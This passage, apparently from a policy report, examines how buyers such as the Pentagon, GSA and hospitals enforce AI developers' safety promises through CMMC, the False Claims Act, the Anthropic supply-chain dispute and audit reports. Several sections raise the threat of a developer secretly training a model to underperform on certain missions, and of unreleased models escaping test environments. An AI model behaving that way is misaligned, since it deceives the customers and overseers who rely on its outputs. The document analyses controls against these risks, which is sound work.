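MORSECORP also admitted that it used another company to host its email from 2018 to 2022 without ensuring that the host met the required security standards. For the three years up to January 2021, when it reported its score, it had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems.

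The consultant's review was accurate, but it didn't help the Pentagon for almost a year because the consultant reported to MORSECORP. A customer that wants an outside review to protect it should require the reviewer to send it the result, or at least require the vendor to pass on any bad result by a fixed date.

### Outside certification and its suspension

The Pentagon designed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to verify that contractors had done what their contracts already required. It has three levels, and the level a contractor needs depends on the information it holds.

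| Level | Requirements | Planned assessor | Requirement since the 2026 suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 basic requirements, for non-public contract information | The contractor, every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | The 110 requirements of SP 800-171, for controlled unclassified information | The contractor for some contracts, an accredited private assessor for others | Self-assessment every three years |
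| 3 | Stricter requirements, for information that advanced attackers are likely to seek | Government assessors | No Level 3 certification |

The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) also requires contractors at both remaining levels to affirm every year that they still comply. A senior company official makes this affirmation, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki, and a Level 2 assessment lapses without it. CISA's form required no such renewal. A contractor with certain gaps at Level 2 can get conditional status but must close them within 180 days.

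GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the Pentagon had simplified the programme after complaints about its complexity and planned to phase it in over three years. GAO found that the plans covered six of the seven elements of a comprehensive strategy, but only partly identified the external factors that could stop the programme meeting its goals. Phase 1, which relied on self-assessments, began on 10 November 2025. Phase 2 would have started a year later and required many contractors to pass an outside assessment before they could win a contract.

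In *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, published on 13 July 2026, the Department of War suspended Phase 2 before it began and ordered a 60-day review. On 3 September, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*, the Pentagon's head of contracting policy told contracting officers to remove requirements for third-party assessments from open solicitations and existing contracts. The pause was still in place when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November.

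The contractors' duty to protect information did not change, and the Pentagon said it would carry out "select government-led assessments". But most contractors again calculate their own scores for the database.

### What the outside checks would have cost

The Pentagon gave cost as its main reason for the suspension. It cited estimates from the federal Small Business Administration that certification costs a small business $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 if it can assess itself. If these figures are right, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without the outside assessor. This suggests that businesses spend most of the money on security and preparation, though the comparison is rough because the two groups of businesses may differ.

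The replies to the Pentagon's request for comments support the same conclusion. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* describes internal summaries of 997 responses, obtained by Federal News Network. Respondents frequently mentioned software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty about what they had to protect. Some also complained about the price of outside assessments. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that more than half of respondents favoured pausing CMMC and making some reforms, but a contractor could want that without objecting to outside checks in themselves.

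The head of a five-employee company told the November hearing that it had been quoted just under $200,000, or nearly $40,000 per employee, to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and make any necessary fixes. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that he wanted the government to mark sensitive information more clearly, so that fewer companies would have to protect whole systems because of a few files. He did not ask for a lower standard. AI customers could also make their requirements too broad by demanding every safety process for every model a developer runs, including small ones that pose little danger.

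The Pentagon also pointed to a shortage of qualified assessors, according to GRF CPAs' *CMMC Phase II Suspended* (2026). Requiring thousands of companies to pass an assessment before winning work can exclude good suppliers that are still waiting for one. The shortage is a reason to phase the requirement in more slowly, or to start with the contractors whose information matters most. It is a weaker reason to stop requiring assessments, because assessors will not train staff for work that the government may cancel.

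Davies raised a different objection, that "compliance doesn't equal security" because an assessment checks a company at one point in time. She is right, but a self-assessment has the same weakness, and the company may also overrate itself. In July the Pentagon asked industry whether self-assessments improve cybersecurity in practice (Holland & Knight, 2026), having already decided to rely on them in the meantime.

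The government has not settled on a replacement. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the review's task force outlined short- and medium-term steps, including more consistent guidance for assessors, clearer marking, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and perhaps a narrower restart of Phase 2. As of late October, the Pentagon had approved none of them. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and has an obvious interest in the programme's survival, says it would support reducing duplicate documentation and inconsistent interpretations.

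Some private customers have kept the requirement that the Pentagon dropped. In a summer 2026 survey, only 23.3% of prime contractors, the companies that contract directly with the government, said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors, while 39.5% were still deciding. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports these figures from Redspin, which sells assessments and so benefits if demand looks strong. Still, the survey suggests that a large customer can require an outside check without a government rule, at least when assessors and a standard already exist.

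### How the False Claims Act punishes a false statement

With outside certification suspended, the Pentagon relies more on the threat of punishment, mainly under the False Claims Act.

The first is a false claim for federal money, usually an invoice. An invoice can count as false even if it is accurate about the hours worked or the parts delivered. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the parents of a girl who died after treatment at a Massachusetts clinic sued its owner for billing a public health programme while employing unqualified staff. The US Supreme Court held that a company can be liable if it bills for specific services without disclosing that it violated an important requirement, and the omission makes the bill misleading. A contractor that bills the Army while hiding that it has ignored its security obligations can be liable for the same reason.

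A company that never bills the government can also be liable if it causes someone else to submit a false claim. Swiss Automation, an Illinois company that machined parts for the Pentagon's prime contractors, paid $421,234 over inadequate protection of technical drawings, according to the Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*. The law might therefore also cover an AI developer that sells to an agency through a cloud company, if a safety requirement applied to the developer.

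The government must also prove that the company acted knowingly. Under the Act, this means the company was aware that the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. An honest mistake is not enough. The consultant's report made knowledge much easier to prove in MORSECORP's case, because after July 2022 the company could hardly say it believed its score of 104 was accurate.

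The violation must also be material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay. The Supreme Court called this standard "demanding" in *Escobar*. Labelling a requirement a condition of payment does not by itself make it material. If the government knows that a contractor is violating a requirement and pays in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement is not material. An agency that knows vendors are breaking their safety promises and still pays them in full could therefore lose the ability to punish the next vendor that does so.

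A company that loses owes three times the government's damages, plus a penalty for each false claim. A private person, usually an employee, can start the case on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. The share is normally 15% to 25% if the government takes over the case and 25% to 30% if it does not. MORSECORP's whistleblower received $851,000, or about 18.5%.

Most companies settle before a court tests these steps on their conduct. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) counts 17 settlements since the Justice Department launched its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in 2021, and notes that very few companies have litigated. A settlement is weaker evidence than a verdict because it shows that the company preferred paying to fighting the case. The 17 selected cases also don't show how common false scores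 are among contractors.

The largest settlement came on 3 November 2026, when ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, two related defence and aerospace companies, agreed to pay $13 million. The government alleged that consultants had told ILC in 2018, and again in 2024, that dozens of required controls were missing. Based on their findings, ILC would have scored −59 and 21 if it had had the security plans needed to calculate a score. ILC Astrospace had posted no score, and the government alleged that this made it ineligible for some of the contracts it won. ILC did not admit liability, and its parent company said it had resolved the problems before settling, according to *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government* (Starks, 2026).

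Ten days later, Johnson Controls agreed to pay $5 million over alleged failures to keep adequate security plans and control access to protected information. Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) reports that the case involved 25 contracts and subcontracts for heating, air conditioning and related building products.

A July 2025 case is a closer parallel to AI because it concerned the security of a product rather than the seller's own network. Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold the government genetic sequencing machines whose software contained security vulnerabilities. The Justice Department objected to Illumina's processes as well as its product, saying the company lacked systems to find and fix those vulnerabilities, according to Hogan Lovells.

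The government did not base its case against ILC on any particular cyberattack or data breach. Being able to bring a case before any harm occurs may be the Act's most useful feature for AI safety, because a customer should be able to complain about a skipped biological-weapons test before it leads to harm.

### When lying still pays

A company that cares only about money will lie if

G > p × F

where G is what it gains by lying, p is the chance that someone catches it, and F is what it then loses. The formula shows that triple damages deter less than they seem to.

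Suppose a contractor saves $1 million by skipping security controls, and a court would value the government's loss at the same amount. With triple damages, F is $3 million, and lying is profitable unless the chance of being caught is above one in three. Settlements are often cheaper. Half of ILC's $13 million settlement was restitution, so Arnold & Porter infer that the government used a multiplier of two. At that rate, F falls to $2 million, and the chance of being caught would have to exceed one in two to make lying unprofitable. If legal fees and lost contracts cost the contractor another $3 million, F rises to $5 million and a chance above one in five is enough.

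For a small company, the settlement alone may be a weak deterrent. Swiss Automation paid $421,234, not much more than the $388,600 that the Small Business Administration estimates a small business spends when it can assess itself. A company that weighed just those two amounts would comply only if it thought its chance of being caught was above 92%. This is an illustration, since nobody has published what Swiss Automation saved and the company will have had other costs. But it suggests that the government should not rely on such settlements in place of inspections.

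The chance of being caught depends heavily on employees. Whistleblowers started 11 of the 17 cases that Arnold & Porter count, and they typically had some responsibility for security or information technology. ILC's former director of security, who said he had raised his concerns inside the company before he sued, will receive $2.35 million. He also claimed that he lost his job for speaking up, and ILC appears to have settled that claim for $180,000.

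The whistleblower reward can make up for a lack of inspections, because the people who know that a score is false already work for the contractor. At an AI developer, the engineers who run dangerous-capability tests would know if the company had skipped one. They could sue on the government's behalf only if the developer had made a false claim for federal money, so the case would depend on what the developer had promised.

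### Writing a promise that someone can enforce

MORSECORP's case was straightforward because the company had reported a score on a published scale by a certain date, and a consultant using the same scale got a very different score. If the company had told the Army only that it took cybersecurity seriously, the consultant's report would have been embarrassing but would not have proved the statement false. Courts often treat such vague boasts as "puffery", sales talk that no reasonable buyer would rely on.

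AI developers' promises vary in the same way. The statements in the table's second column are illustrations, and a real contract would need more detail.

| Hard to enforce | Easier to enforce | What could prove it false |
|---|---|---|
| "We take safety seriously." | Before each release, staff outside the team that built the model tested it for help with biological weapons, using the attached protocol. | Missing or late test records |
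| "We protect our models." | Nobody can copy the weights without written approval from two named officers. | A copy in the access logs with no approval |
| "We monitor internal use." | The company logs every tool its unreleased models use, and a person reviews each alert within 24 hours. | Gaps in the logs, or alerts that nobody opened |
| "We will pause if a model becomes too dangerous." | In the past year, the company released no model that scored above the limit in the attached test. | A test result above the limit, followed by a release |

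The second statement in the last row is about the past, so an auditor can verify it. A developer that breaks a promise to pause can say that it made the promise sincerely but circumstances changed. CMMC's annual affirmation is also about the past, because the official who signs it has to say whether the company has kept its earlier promise. An AI contract could require a similar affirmation.

A company will tend to do what a precise statement measures and neglect the rest. A developer could follow the attached protocol exactly but use testers who are not very good at getting a model to reveal dangerous abilities. The Pentagon's method at least weights each gap by how much damage it could do. AI safety has no agreed list of requirements to weight, so a single score would look more exact than anyone's knowledge justifies. For now, separate factual statements like those in the table would be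 more honest.

### What a private customer lacks

The False Claims Act protects federal money, so if a developer lied to the hospital about its tests, the hospital would have to rely on other law to recover its own fees.

The hospital could sue for breach of contract if the contract included the promise. A court would normally award the loss caused by the breach, not triple that amount. For a skipped biological-weapons test, that loss might be close to nothing. The hospital could also sue for misrepresentation if it signed because of a false statement of fact by the developer, and it might then be able to cancel the contract as well as claim damages. Consumer-protection law forbids deceptive claims in trade, but a regulator often has to enforce it, and the rights of business customers vary from place to place.

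The hospital also has no equivalent of the whistleblower's share, so an employee who told it about a false safety statement would risk losing their job, and perhaps being sued over confidential information, for no reward. Both p and F are therefore smaller for a private customer than for the Pentagon. If it has the bargaining power, the hospital could raise F by writing a fixed payment or a right to cancel into the contract, and raise p by demanding records or an outside audit.

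## The US government as a buyer of AI: the Anthropic dispute and GSA's contract clause

The federal government can put far more pressure on a supplier than the hospital can. In early 2026, the Pentagon used that pressure to try to make Anthropic drop two restrictions on how the military could use its models. A week after the dispute peaked, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy through, published a draft clause for AI purchases. In both cases, the government wanted freedom to use a model as it saw fit and focused much less on how the developer tests and contains its models.

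### A contract with two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's main model, in 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. In March 2025, the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. In July, it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

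The US government vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting the company a Top Secret facility clearance, and it authorised Claude for the most sensitive unclassified work. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before deploying it, and Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests. The Pentagon uses these second-party checks to find out whether the model is secure and does its job.

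Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce either ban because it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and the monitoring software in Claude Gov could neither block a request nor report one to the company. Anthropic therefore had to rely on the Pentagon's promise about what it would do, with no way to check, which is usually the customer's position.

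### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic must remove all its usage restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two bans. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about the bans by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

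Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. He objected to mass surveillance because AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For instance, an agency might lawfully hold many scattered records about each citizen but have too few analysts to do much with them. A model could combine the records for everyone. Restricting the government to "lawful" uses would then be a weaker limit than it sounds, because Congress wrote the law when such surveillance was impractical.

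The Pentagon answered that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. In January, he had already ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Michael also worried that a commander under attack couldn't wait for a software company to answer the phone. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a December meeting that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans.

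Both sides had reasonable grounds for not signing. A developer that believes its model will kill the wrong people should not sell it for that use, and a military should not rely on a tool whose maker might disapprove of the mission. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have ended an ordinary commercial dispute.

On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to reconcile treating the company as a security risk with declaring it essential to national security. Amodei publicly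 refused on the 26th.

### The order to stop, and OpenAI's agreement

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that already depended on it, like the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He also declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which would have covered a contractor that used Claude only to answer customers' emails.

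Agencies complied quickly. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. The Treasury and the State Department also cut ties with Anthropic. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers asked the company what the designation meant for them.

Most of the pressure came from the government's power over other customers. The 2025 agreement was worth at most $100 million a year on average. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026, at least 20 times the agreement's average annual value. Anthropic had a strong incentive to overstate the harm, but the government did not rebut the estimate. No private customer could apply similar pressure. The hospital can stop buying from a developer, but it can make its own suppliers stop only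 if they value its business more than the developer's products.

OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost its place as a supplier. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In a memo to his staff that The Information later published, Amodei called it "safety theater" and accused both of lying about it. His opinion should carry little weight by itself, because OpenAI was a competitor about to take his customer.

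A safety layer could in principle be stronger than Anthropic's contractual bans, because software can refuse a forbidden request, while a contract term the vendor can't monitor relies entirely on the customer's honesty. But the layer offers no protection if the customer can switch it off, or if the contract obliges the vendor to remove any refusal the customer dislikes. To compare the two deals, an outsider would need to know who controls the layer, who sees what it blocks, and what happens when the two sides disagree about a block.

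### What the Pentagon said it feared

Michael set out the case for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth had announced it. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation and that the company had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

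The technical part of this case was weak. Anthropic has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, so it can't alter the model or turn it off. The model also does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon can test before accepting. The complaint that Anthropic had questioned an operation concerned a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software vendor, and Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

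In court, the government narrowed its argument. It said Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude by training it, without telling the Pentagon, to behave according to the company's own moral views. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, but said Anthropic was different because the Pentagon could no longer trust the company.

This narrower fear is worth taking seriously, whether or not it applies to Anthropic. A model might work normally in every trial and then give subtly worse answers about a particular kind of mission, so the buyer has to depend on how the developer trained the model and who could interfere.

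If that was the real worry, process requirements were an obvious remedy. The Pentagon could have asked for records of every change to the training of Claude Gov, approval of each change by two named people, and a comparison of what each new version and its predecessor refused. It could have sent its own inspectors to verify the records. It could have made the same demands of OpenAI and every other supplier, since their models are black boxes too. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no discussion of less intrusive measures in the government's file. But the government kept negotiating. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

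### Two courts and two statutes

The Pentagon had based its designation on two separate laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March, and the courts reached opposite results. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Center for Democracy & Technology, technology trade associations and a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute filed one supporting the government.

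| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court (D.C. Circuit), three judges |
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose manipulation counts as a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | Suspended the measures, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
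| Effect | Permanent injunction against the government-wide order, the ban on contractors' other dealings and the § 3252 designation | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its own contracts |

Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had silently refused the contract term. Lin pointed out that the two bans had been in place for years while officials praised Claude and raised its clearances. The record contained no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. In their posts, Trump and Hegseth had also tied the punishment to the company's "arrogance" and ideology.

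She also held that § 3252 did not apply to Anthropic, because Congress passed it to deal with adversaries who covertly sabotage systems, and Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. The statute also gave Hegseth no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The process was defective too, because Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the same time.

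Lin gave Anthropic only part of what it asked for. She rejected its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers and ruled for several agencies that had taken only interim steps or none. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another AI vendor.

The D.C. Circuit started from a broader definition. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may sabotage a system, introduce unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote for the majority that this risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had acknowledged building restrictions into Claude that prevent it from doing certain tasks. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear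 that the company would use this ability to block work the Pentagon considered authorised.

This reading also made Anthropic's lack of access to deployed models irrelevant. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain the Pentagon even if the company never accessed the model again. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had skipped mandatory procedures but called the error harmless. On free speech, it found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, rather than its advocacy, had prompted the designation.

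Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her distinction seems important for buyers, who can plan around a restriction or buy elsewhere if they know about it before the sale. A secret restriction can block a use when the customer most needs it. The majority's definition covers both disclosed and secret restrictions, so it gives developers less reason to disclose them.

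The two courts disagreed about the government's motive, but their views are easier to reconcile if each measure is considered separately. Anthropic's refusal of the contract term is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop a defence contractor from using Claude in its civilian business, or why the Treasury had to give it up. Retaliation explains those measures better. The law currently follows roughly this division, since the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own contracts while Lin's injunction blocks the other measures.

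Even the surviving exclusion is narrower than Hegseth's original post. According to Mondaq, contractors must remove Anthropic's products only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. The Pentagon had set a 30 September deadline for ending all its own Anthropic-related activities.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the majority stretched a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors to presumptively cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted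 that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the company's terms barred weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions go beyond the two bans Lin described, and Anthropic had offered to drop nearly all its restrictions except those two bans. Anthropic had gone public the day before at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, so the designation had not ruined it. However, Lin's injunction had blocked the broadest measures since March, and investors might have valued the company differently if the government had been able to enforce them.

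The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives other developers an incentive to train their models to refuse fewer dangerous requests, because the Pentagon might regard a refusal as manipulation. A developer could instead sell the military a separate version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic already did with Claude Gov, and keep its usual safeguards for everyone else. That would limit the effect on safety, but the developer would then have to secure a second set of weights with weaker safeguards.

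### GSA's proposed clause

Hegseth's "any lawful use" term applied to the military, and GSA's proposed clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, would bring similar language to civilian agencies. GSA published one draft on 6 March 2026, a week after Trump's order, and another on 17 June. The table sorts the drafts' main subjects by whether they concern the product, the developer's process, or disclosure.

| Subject | Kind of requirement | Use to an agency |
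|---|---|---|
| Lawful use and non-refusal | Product | The model does what the agency asks, within the law |
| Data rights | Process, but only for handling data | The agency controls what happens to its information |
| Incident notice within 72 hours | Disclosure | The agency learns of a problem early |
| Flow-down to the model's developer | Extends other terms | The agency can reach a company it has no contract with |
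| Documentation | Disclosure | The agency knows more about what it is buying |
| Testing by the government | Check on the product | The agency gets evidence that the vendor did not produce |
| Notice and cure before termination | Remedy | The vendor can fix a breach before it loses the contract |

Of the seven, only data rights directly governs a process, namely the handling of the agency's data. None of them by itself requires a developer to test for dangerous capabilities before release, keep a model inside its test environment, monitor internal use, or give someone the authority to stop a release.

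Some of the clause's terms would still be useful to a customer that wanted safety processes. The flow-down term would close a gap in CISA's form, which component developers did not have to sign. The incident-notice term could also cover safety, depending on how "incident" is defined. If it means only a breach of government data, the vendor would not have to report an unreleased model escaping from a test. If it includes serious events anywhere on the developer's systems, the vendor would have to report the escape within three days. GSA could also include the results of dangerous-capability tests in the documents it asks for.

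A contract term that forbids refusals based on the vendor's own policies can work against safety. Developers train models to refuse some requests because the answers could help someone build a weapon. A malicious government employee might make such a request, or an intruder might make it from a stolen government account. The term would make it harder for the developer to keep these refusals in place, unless it made an exception for them.

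Agencies have a legitimate complaint about refusals. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Public health staff may well need information that a developer would not want its model to give the general public. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with the CDC and its partners to adapt the model's use to the agency's mission and expertise. A contract could require the vendor to make such adaptations and to resolve wrongful refusals by a deadline, while leaving the safeguards in place for users who don't need the information.

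Vague terms are risky for vendors to sign because a knowing breach could expose them to liability under the False Claims Act. A developer can't promise that a model will never wrongly refuse a lawful request, since nobody can predict everything a model will do. It could promise to measure how often the model wrongly refuses prompts from an agreed set and to keep that rate below a stated limit.

The White House's general instructions on buying AI have similar priorities. In memorandum M-25-22, from April 2025, OMB sought to protect the government as a customer by telling agencies to avoid depending on one vendor and to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. In M-26-04, from December 2025, it told agencies to buy language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and to obtain supporting documents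 such as the vendor's acceptable use policy. An agency could comply with both memoranda and learn little about whether the developer can contain its most capable models.

### The case for buying only from developers that pass a safety review

A government could use the same power to demand more safety. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, has argued for using procurement this way, drawing on the example of cybersecurity. In May 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed safety reviews before federal purchases of AI.

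Procurement has some advantages over regulation. A government can set conditions on its own purchases without regulating companies that don't want its business. It can start with a few contracts and change the terms if they work badly. Safety processes also benefit other customers. If a developer improves the security of its weights to win a federal contract, the model a hospital uses also becomes harder to steal. The government also has a better reason than any private buyer to pay for such precautions.

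Whether a developer accepts a condition depends on how much business it covers. Suppose a review would cost a developer $300 million, mostly by delaying a release. A developer that cared only about money would give up a contract worth $100 million a year, the most that Anthropic's agreement would have averaged, rather than agree to the review. It would agree if all federal agencies applied the same condition and their business together was worth $1 billion a year. The $300 million and $1 billion figures are invented, but the example suggests that one agency acting alone may get little from a large developer.

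Anthropic risked billions of dollars in revenue to keep two restrictions on use, which shows that the threat of lost sales doesn't always make a developer comply. Another developer might also refuse a safety review it considered misguided, or might decide that it can do without federal customers. A procurement rule would then not bind that developer, and the government might lose access to a model it needs. A law that applied to all frontier developers would bind them whether or not they sold to the government.

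The conflict of interest inside the government may be harder to solve. An agency will be tempted to pass a model it needs urgently and may be tempted to fail one from a supplier it is angry with. In the Anthropic case, the official who wrote the risk assessment was also trying to get the company to sign. A review before purchase would be more credible if a separate body carried it out, applied published criteria to every developer, and gave the company a chance to answer before the decision took effect.

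A review at the point of purchase would also come too late to prevent harm during development, such as a model escaping from a test environment. The government could address this by basing a developer's eligibility on records covering the previous year, including tests of models it had not yet released.

A future administration could also reverse the condition. In January 2026, OMB ended the requirement for secure-software attestations with a single memorandum, and Hegseth made "any lawful use" a standard term with another. Congress could make a safety condition more durable by putting it in a statute. It could also forbid agencies from using their purchasing power to make a developer weaken safeguards, such as those against helping with biological weapons. Without such a limit, a developer that designs its safety practices to meet the government's purchasing requirements could face different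 requirements after the next election.

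## What ordinary business customers get: questionnaires, SOC 2 reports, certificates and standard terms

An ordinary business has much less power over a developer than the Pentagon or GSA does, but it has a routine for buying software. It sends the vendor a questionnaire, collects reports and certificates from the vendor's online "trust centre", signs a contract, and reviews the file every year. If the hospital follows this routine with a frontier developer, it will learn a lot about how the company protects patient notes but very little about how it decides that a model is safe to release.

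### The questionnaire

The hospital's security team would first ask whether the developer encrypts the notes, who can read them, and whether it trains models on them. Large vendors get so many of these questions that they write the answers in advance. Google has done this for the checklist of FISC, a Japanese body that issues security guidelines for financial institutions. Under one item, Google names seven standards it commits to meet during the contract and points to the relevant parts of its data terms. This answer is better than most because a buyer can trace it to a clause.

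The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has written a questionnaire for AI vendors. Its questions follow a catalogue of 243 controls that covers the security of models as well as ordinary cloud security. The vendor chooses which service to answer for, and the Alliance can post the answers in a public registry. At the registry's first level, the vendor assesses itself. A higher level adds an outside assessment, so buyers should check a vendor's level.

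Some websites collect vendors' answers so that buyers don't have to ask. TrustAtlas marks several facts about OpenAI as "verified", but most of the evidence it links to is on OpenAI's own website. StackPosture is more careful. It left a claim about where OpenAI stores data as pending because OpenAI had not repeated it on the pages StackPosture checked. But even on StackPosture, "verified" can mean only that someone found the vendor's statement.

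A false answer might help the hospital in a later lawsuit, but the contract can limit how much it helps. OpenAI's standard agreement, for example, replaces all earlier communications between the parties, written or oral. If the hospital chose the developer because of a particular answer, it should attach that answer to the contract.

### What the reports and certificates cover

Business customers commonly ask next for a SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on a service company's controls. The developer's managers describe the system the report will cover, such as the API and the staff and servers behind it. They must have the report cover security, and may add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The developer then hires an independent accounting firm to examine the controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

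For a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed as of a single date. For a Type II report, the accountant also tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. Type II is much stronger evidence, because a company can design a good control and then ignore it.

Accountants test many controls by sampling. If the developer claims to remove departing employees' access within a day, the accountant might pick 25 departures and check the logs. If the developer is late 5% of the time, at random, the chance that the sample includes no late removals is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%. If it is late 2% of the time, the chance is about 60%. Sampling is tolerable for a control that a company uses hundreds of times a year, when a single failure rarely does much harm. It would be a poor way to check frontier model releases, because a developer makes only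 a few a year and one bad release could be a disaster. An auditor should look at all of them.

The accountant lists any failures found but may still give a favourable opinion if the failures were minor or other controls made up for them. The hospital should therefore read the list as well as the opinion.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. A company decides which teams, sites and services its management system covers, assesses the risks, and explains which of the standard's 93 reference controls it uses. A certification body reviews documents, interviews staff and samples records. The certification body returns every year and reassesses the whole system after three years.

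ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. The company has to assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on individuals and society, assign responsibility for them, and correct problems. Of the usual documents, this one comes closest to covering safety in the broad sense. But the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, as it does in a frontier safety framework.

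| Document | Who sets the scope | Who checks | What they examine | What the hospital may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | The developer | An accounting firm it hires | The design of controls on one date | The controls looked adequate on paper |
| SOC 2 Type II | The developer | An accounting firm it hires | Design, plus samples of records from a period | The controls mostly worked during that period |
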